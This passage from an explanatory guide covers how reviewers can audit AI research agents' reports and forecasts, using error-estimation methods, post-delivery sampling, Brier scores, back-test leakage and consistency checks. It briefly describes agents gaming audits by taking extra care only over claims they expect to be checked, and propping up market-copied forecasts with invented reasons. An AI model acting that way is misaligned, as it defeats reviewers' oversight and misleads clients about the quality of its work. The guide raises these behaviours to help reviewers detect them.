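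Errors of a kind that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate. This problem is worst when the reviewers are two copies of one AI model. If both return the same list of 12 errors, the formula gives 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, which implies that none remain. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise. For instance, if Ana reads only the code and Ben only the text, they will find few errors in common.

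*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on software requirements documents with 15 to 29 known errors. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version met the researchers' standard for accuracy, and with three, their preferred version's estimates were typically 27% too low. An estimate from two reviewers is best read as a rough minimum. If it suggests that many errors remain, the report needs more work, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few remain.

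The other method, which Harlan Mills proposed for software in 1972, uses planted errors. If a researcher plants 20 errors in a copy of the report and the reviewer finds 15 of them along with nine real ones, the reviewer seems to find 75% of errors. There are then probably 9 / 0.75 = 12 real errors, of which three remain undetected. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which would leave between one and nine real errors undetected.

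The estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. It also depends heavily on which kinds of error are planted. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures taken from another company's accounts, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds, such as figures with two digits swapped. If the reviewer in our example found 44% of real errors instead of 75%, about 11 would remain instead of three.

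### Choosing the items after delivery

The reviewer should choose the sample only after the agent has delivered its work. An agent that knows which claims the reviewer will check can take more care over those than over the rest, and the sample will then be a poor guide to the report as a whole. The same goes for a person who tidies up an agent's work before handing it over.

*MisleadQA* (2026) froze its dataset of questions, then used a fixed random seed to select 150 for human checking, without looking at how models had answered them. A reviewer can do the same for a report by saving the delivered files, numbering the claims and only then drawing a seed. An agent that knew the seed and the numbering in advance could work out which claims would be checked. Bodkin and colleagues similarly tell staff about an audit only once the auditors have prepared for it, and hold the meeting soon afterwards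 so that nobody has time to cram.

Replacing a selected claim when its evidence is missing removes the worst-documented claims from the sample. When auditors test whether a company follows its own procedures, the PCAOB ordinarily has them count an item with missing evidence as a failure.

Sampling the report's contents can't reveal what the agent left out. The PCAOB makes this point about unrecorded sales, which an auditor can find by starting from shipping documents but not by sampling recorded sales. Similarly, a reviewer can draw some of the items to check from the request or the original plan. In the earlier case, this could have exposed the four experiments that never started.

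### Errors that share a cause

Agents' errors tend to come in groups, because one faulty step affects everything that depends on it. If a bad join affects 40 of an analysis's 400 claims, a random sample of 60 will almost certainly include some of them. But if it affects only 10, the sample will miss them all about 19% of the time. Checking a few claims from each stage of the work avoids this.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a literature review that used language models to select and read papers, shows why the stages need separate samples. An engineer redid a random sample of the models' decisions without having seen what the models decided.

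| Stage | Decisions or records checked | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | 322 | 91.4% |
| Deciding eligibility from the full text | 186 | 80.1% |
| Extracting data | 139 | 85.6% |

Checking only a sample from the screening stage would have made the models look considerably more reliable than they were at judging full papers. A disagreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong, but a reviewer with more time should check the full-text stage next.

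When a sample turns up an error, the reviewer should find its cause before correcting it. A typing slip may affect only one claim, but if the cause is a faulty join, the reviewer has to recheck every number that came from the joined table, including those outside the sample.

### When every row passes and every row is wrong

Checking more rows won't reveal a wrong definition if the reviewer uses the same definition to check them. Suppose the agent in the turnout example produces a table with one row per county. A reviewer draws 60 rows at random, compares the votes and registrations with official records, repeats the division, and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that at most 5% of the rows contain such mistakes. But the agent divided by registered voters throughout, so every turnout figure is wrong for the official's question.

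Checking more rows won't help. All the rows are wrong, but a reviewer who accepts the agent's definition detects none of the errors. The effective error rate in the formula is therefore zero, and so is the chance of finding an error, however large the sample. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and warns that an unsuitable procedure can miss an error even when the auditor applies it to every item. In the vote-by-mail study, a reviewer comparing row by row would have missed the outdated definition of adoption in the same way.

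The reviewer can avoid this by working from the official's question and calculating turnout for one county before looking at the agent's figure. Every row is wrong, so one county is enough to reveal the problem if the reviewer chooses the right denominator. The definition of turnout belongs among the 20 key claims, even if it fills only half a line in the report.

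## How can a forecast be checked before the outcome is known?

Suppose an AI research agent gives a 70% chance that turnout in the next election will exceed 60%. A reviewer can't look up the answer, as they could for a past election, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast is good. Even the result won't be enough to tell. If turnout is only 58%, the agent may have been careless, or it may have been right about the odds, since sound 70% forecasts miss three times in ten. If turnout does exceed 60%, that is very weak evidence for the agent's forecast over a rival's 50%, because the two forecasts gave that result similar chances.

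Until the outcome arrives, a reviewer can look at how the agent did on other questions and at whether the forecast holds together.

### Scoring a track record

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
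|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.125 |

Somebody who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so this forecaster did better than that, despite one bad-looking result.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. Differences between forecasters' scores tend to be small, since being 14 percentage points off on every question raises the average score by only about 0.02.

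Detecting a difference of 0.02 between two forecasters takes a lot of questions. If d is the difference in their average scores and s is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question, the number needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.02, n is about 785. An agent with ten forecasts resolving each week would take a year and a half to reach that number. With only 50 questions, the same test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more.

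Those figures are for independent questions, but a single event can decide many questions at once. If 100 questions all depend on an election in which each party has an even chance, an honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with 90% or 10% to match. The gambler scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses. The average of 0.41 is worse than the honest forecaster's score, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time, so in a contest with enough gamblers, one will probably win.

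### Testing on past questions

Back-testing gives the forecaster only what people knew on some past date and asks about events since then, so the researcher can score the answers immediately. As with the machine learning experiments described earlier, leakage can make the results look much better than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

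The model may have learned the answer in training. AI companies publish a model's knowledge cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, so the date doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded to researchers that it had no record of Joe Biden meeting Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave the date of the meeting as 15 November. This may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. The model's release date is a safer boundary than its stated cutoff, as long as nobody has since added newer information to its instructions.

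Search results can also contain later information, because websites update old pages without changing the date. The researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

Filtering out such pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because a modern search engine ranks old pages using newer data. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 gave prominent results about American politics, although the date had no strong connection with politics until January 2021. A search engine that ranks pages only by the words they contain avoids this, but its results may be less useful.

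The choice of questions in a back-test can also give away the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A back-test run in 2025 could include that question only if it already had an answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer had to be "no", and a model that knew the date of the test could work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another.

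Questions written from news stories have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

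A forecaster may also copy other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5's answers on one benchmark had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but at that correlation the score mostly measures the market. Following the market may be sensible, but a client who pays for an agent's forecast probably wants more than the market price, which anyone can look up.

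If an agent's report cites a back-test, the reviewer should ask when the model came out, what its searches returned and who chose the questions. Forecasts saved before the events are better evidence. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used such forecasts to test models on a live tournament.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

A reviewer can find some errors before the outcome is known by checking whether a report's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent's report gives a 30% chance that the state expands postal voting before the election, and a 50% chance that turnout exceeds 60% if it does. The chance of both must then be 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15%. If another page puts it at 22%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The reviewer can't tell which one from the arithmetic alone, but now knows what to ask about. For example, if the 30% and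 the 22% are both right, the chance that turnout exceeds 60% given expanded postal voting must be about 73%, not 50%.

Other rules work in the same way.

| Rule | An example that breaks it |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 60% for turnout above 60%, and 50% for turnout of 60% or less |
| The same question in other words must get the same answer | 60% for one wording and 45% for the other |
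| An event can't be more likely than something it implies | 40% for turnout above 65%, but 35% for turnout above 60% |
| P(A) must equal P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 40% if B happens, 20% if it doesn't, 50% for B, but 38% overall instead of 30% |

The reviewer should ask the agent each question in a fresh session, because an agent that can see its earlier answers can adjust later ones to match.

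Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether inconsistency predicts poor accuracy. They asked models from 2024 about sets of related events, measured how badly the answers broke ten such rules, and compared this with each forecaster's Brier score on questions that had resolved. Violations of the rule in the postal voting example predicted poor accuracy best, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.92 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Violations of the rule about opposites predicted it poorly (−0.36 to 0.67). All ten rules together gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.85, which was better than the correlations for the models' error rates on a general knowledge test (0.38 and 0.55).

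These correlations compare forecasters with one another. They suggest that an agent that often contradicts itself is probably a worse forecaster than one that rarely does, but an individual forecast can pass every check and still be badly wrong. In the postal voting example, 30%, 50% and 15% are consistent with each other even if the legislature has already rejected the bill and the real chance of A is 2%. A forecaster who says 50% to everything also passes several of the checks.

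Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular consistency rules. It broke those rules less often, but its accuracy did not reliably improve.

The simplest checks may now catch less than they did in 2024. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters have since learned to give probabilities that add up to 100%. De Neufville has worked with an AI forecasting company, but the claim is easy to test on any agent. If an agent fails the test, that is still a good reason to distrust its report.

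### Taking a projection apart

Many forecasts are long written projections that may not contain a single probability. A reviewer can still check the parts. Imagine that a hospital asks an agent how many patients will use its home-monitoring service in five years. The agent reports that the service has 2,000 patients and grew by 25% last year, and calculates

2,000 × 1.25⁵ ≈ 6,100 patients

The arithmetic is correct, so the reviewer traces the inputs to their sources, as with any other number in a report. The hospital's records show that 2,000 people have enrolled since the service began, but only 1,600 still use it. The growth rate is accurate for last year, when the hospital opened a second clinic. In the three years before that, the service grew by 15% a year.

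A reader can next look for a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened elsewhere. If two of 20 comparable services kept up 25% growth for five years, the projection might still be right, but the report would have to explain why this hospital resembles those two. The 20 should include services that closed, because leaving them out will make fast growth look more common than it is.

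The formula also needs checking, because constant percentage growth would eventually exceed the number of possible patients. If only 5,000 people in the area have a condition that the service covers, 6,100 is impossible. The number of years is also worth checking, since using six instead of five would give 7,600.

Finally, the reviewer changes the assumptions to see which ones matter.

| Assumption | Patients in five years | Change from the agent's figure |
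|---|---|---|
| The agent's version | 6,104 | |
| 1,600 patients at the start | 4,883 | −20% |
| 15% growth | 4,023 | −34% |
| 30% growth | 7,426 | +22% |
| 25% growth for two years, then 10% | 4,159 | −32% |
| 1,600 patients at the start and 15% growth | 3,218 | −47% |

The growth rate deserves more of the reviewer's time than the starting figure, which is plainly wrong and easy to correct. A 20% error in the starting figure stays at 20% throughout the forecast, but the error from the agent's use of 25% growth instead of 15% increases each year. After ten years, 15% growth gives a figure 57% below the agent's.

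The hospital can partly check the five-year forecast after one year. The agent's version implies 2,500 patients by then, and the corrected version implies 1,840. If the hospital writes down both numbers now and agrees how to count patients, it can compare them with its records at that point, before it has hired staff for 6,100 patients.

A projection written as a story also needs a check on the combined probability of its steps. If its conclusion requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The conclusion can therefore be unlikely even when the report correctly describes every step as likely.

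### AI forecasters against the best people

On short-term tournament questions, the best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs FutureEval, a series that compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots lost.

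| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), but it doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. For the spring season, Metaculus reported a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been somewhat better.

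The tie also applies only to a team of the best bots. When Wilson ranked bots and people individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a user who picks an AI forecaster without checking its record may get much worse forecasts than the tie suggests.

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. This was the first AI win, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the spring Cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third. The win fits the FutureEval trend but adds little evidence by itself, because the Cup has only about fifty questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) found that few of the spring top ten forecasters were repeating that success partway through the summer, as one would expect if luck plays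 a large part.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. On its index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50 (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, score 68.9. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts for how hard the questions were, though it warns in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

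A score of 68.9 is also far from certainty. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of several events, all of which happened, would get that score, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

### One report from a good forecaster

An agent with an average Brier score of 0.10 over 100 questions might have scored close to 0.10 on all of them, or 0.05 on 90 and 0.55 on the other ten. A score of 0.55 means the agent assigned a probability of about 74% to the wrong answer. A reader who knows only the average can't tell whether the report they are reading is more like the 90 or the ten.

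The report may also be about a subject that the record barely covers. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined for their paper on evaluation pitfalls, 3,353 of the 6,402 questions were about security and defence, mostly from a database of armed conflicts. Only 297 were about health and biology. A hospital would learn little about how well an agent can project patient numbers from the agent's average score on these questions.

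Rare events have little effect on an average Brier score, although they may be what the reader cares about most. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the other questions averages about 0.125. One who has no special insight into the rare events but improves modestly on the even-odds questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10, even though an insurer would prefer the first forecaster.

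Many reports answer conditional questions, which differ from the ones in tournaments. For example, an official deciding whether to expand postal voting wants to know what turnout will be with and without the expansion. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the institute was still preparing a better test.

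Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the official's question. As with Election Day registration, turnout may be higher in states that adopt the policy even if the policy isn't the cause. The institute is using a strategy game to study whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody can do that with an election, so a reviewer has to examine a causal forecast the same way as any other causal claim.

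Alexander also writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it did. One such error proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain by luck.

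A tournament also scores only the probability, not the argument for it. An agent can reach a good number by following a market and then support it with invented reasons without lowering its score. A reader who wants to use the reasons, for instance to decide which part of a plan to change, has to check them separately.

A reviewer can start with the agent's record on questions of the same kind and time horizon, though it will often include very few resolved questions. With only twenty, the reviewer couldn't reliably detect a difference in average Brier score smaller than about 0.13, which is roughly the gap between a superforecaster and somebody who says 50% to everything. For an unusual question, the reviewer will usually learn more by checking the forecast's starting figure and growth rate.
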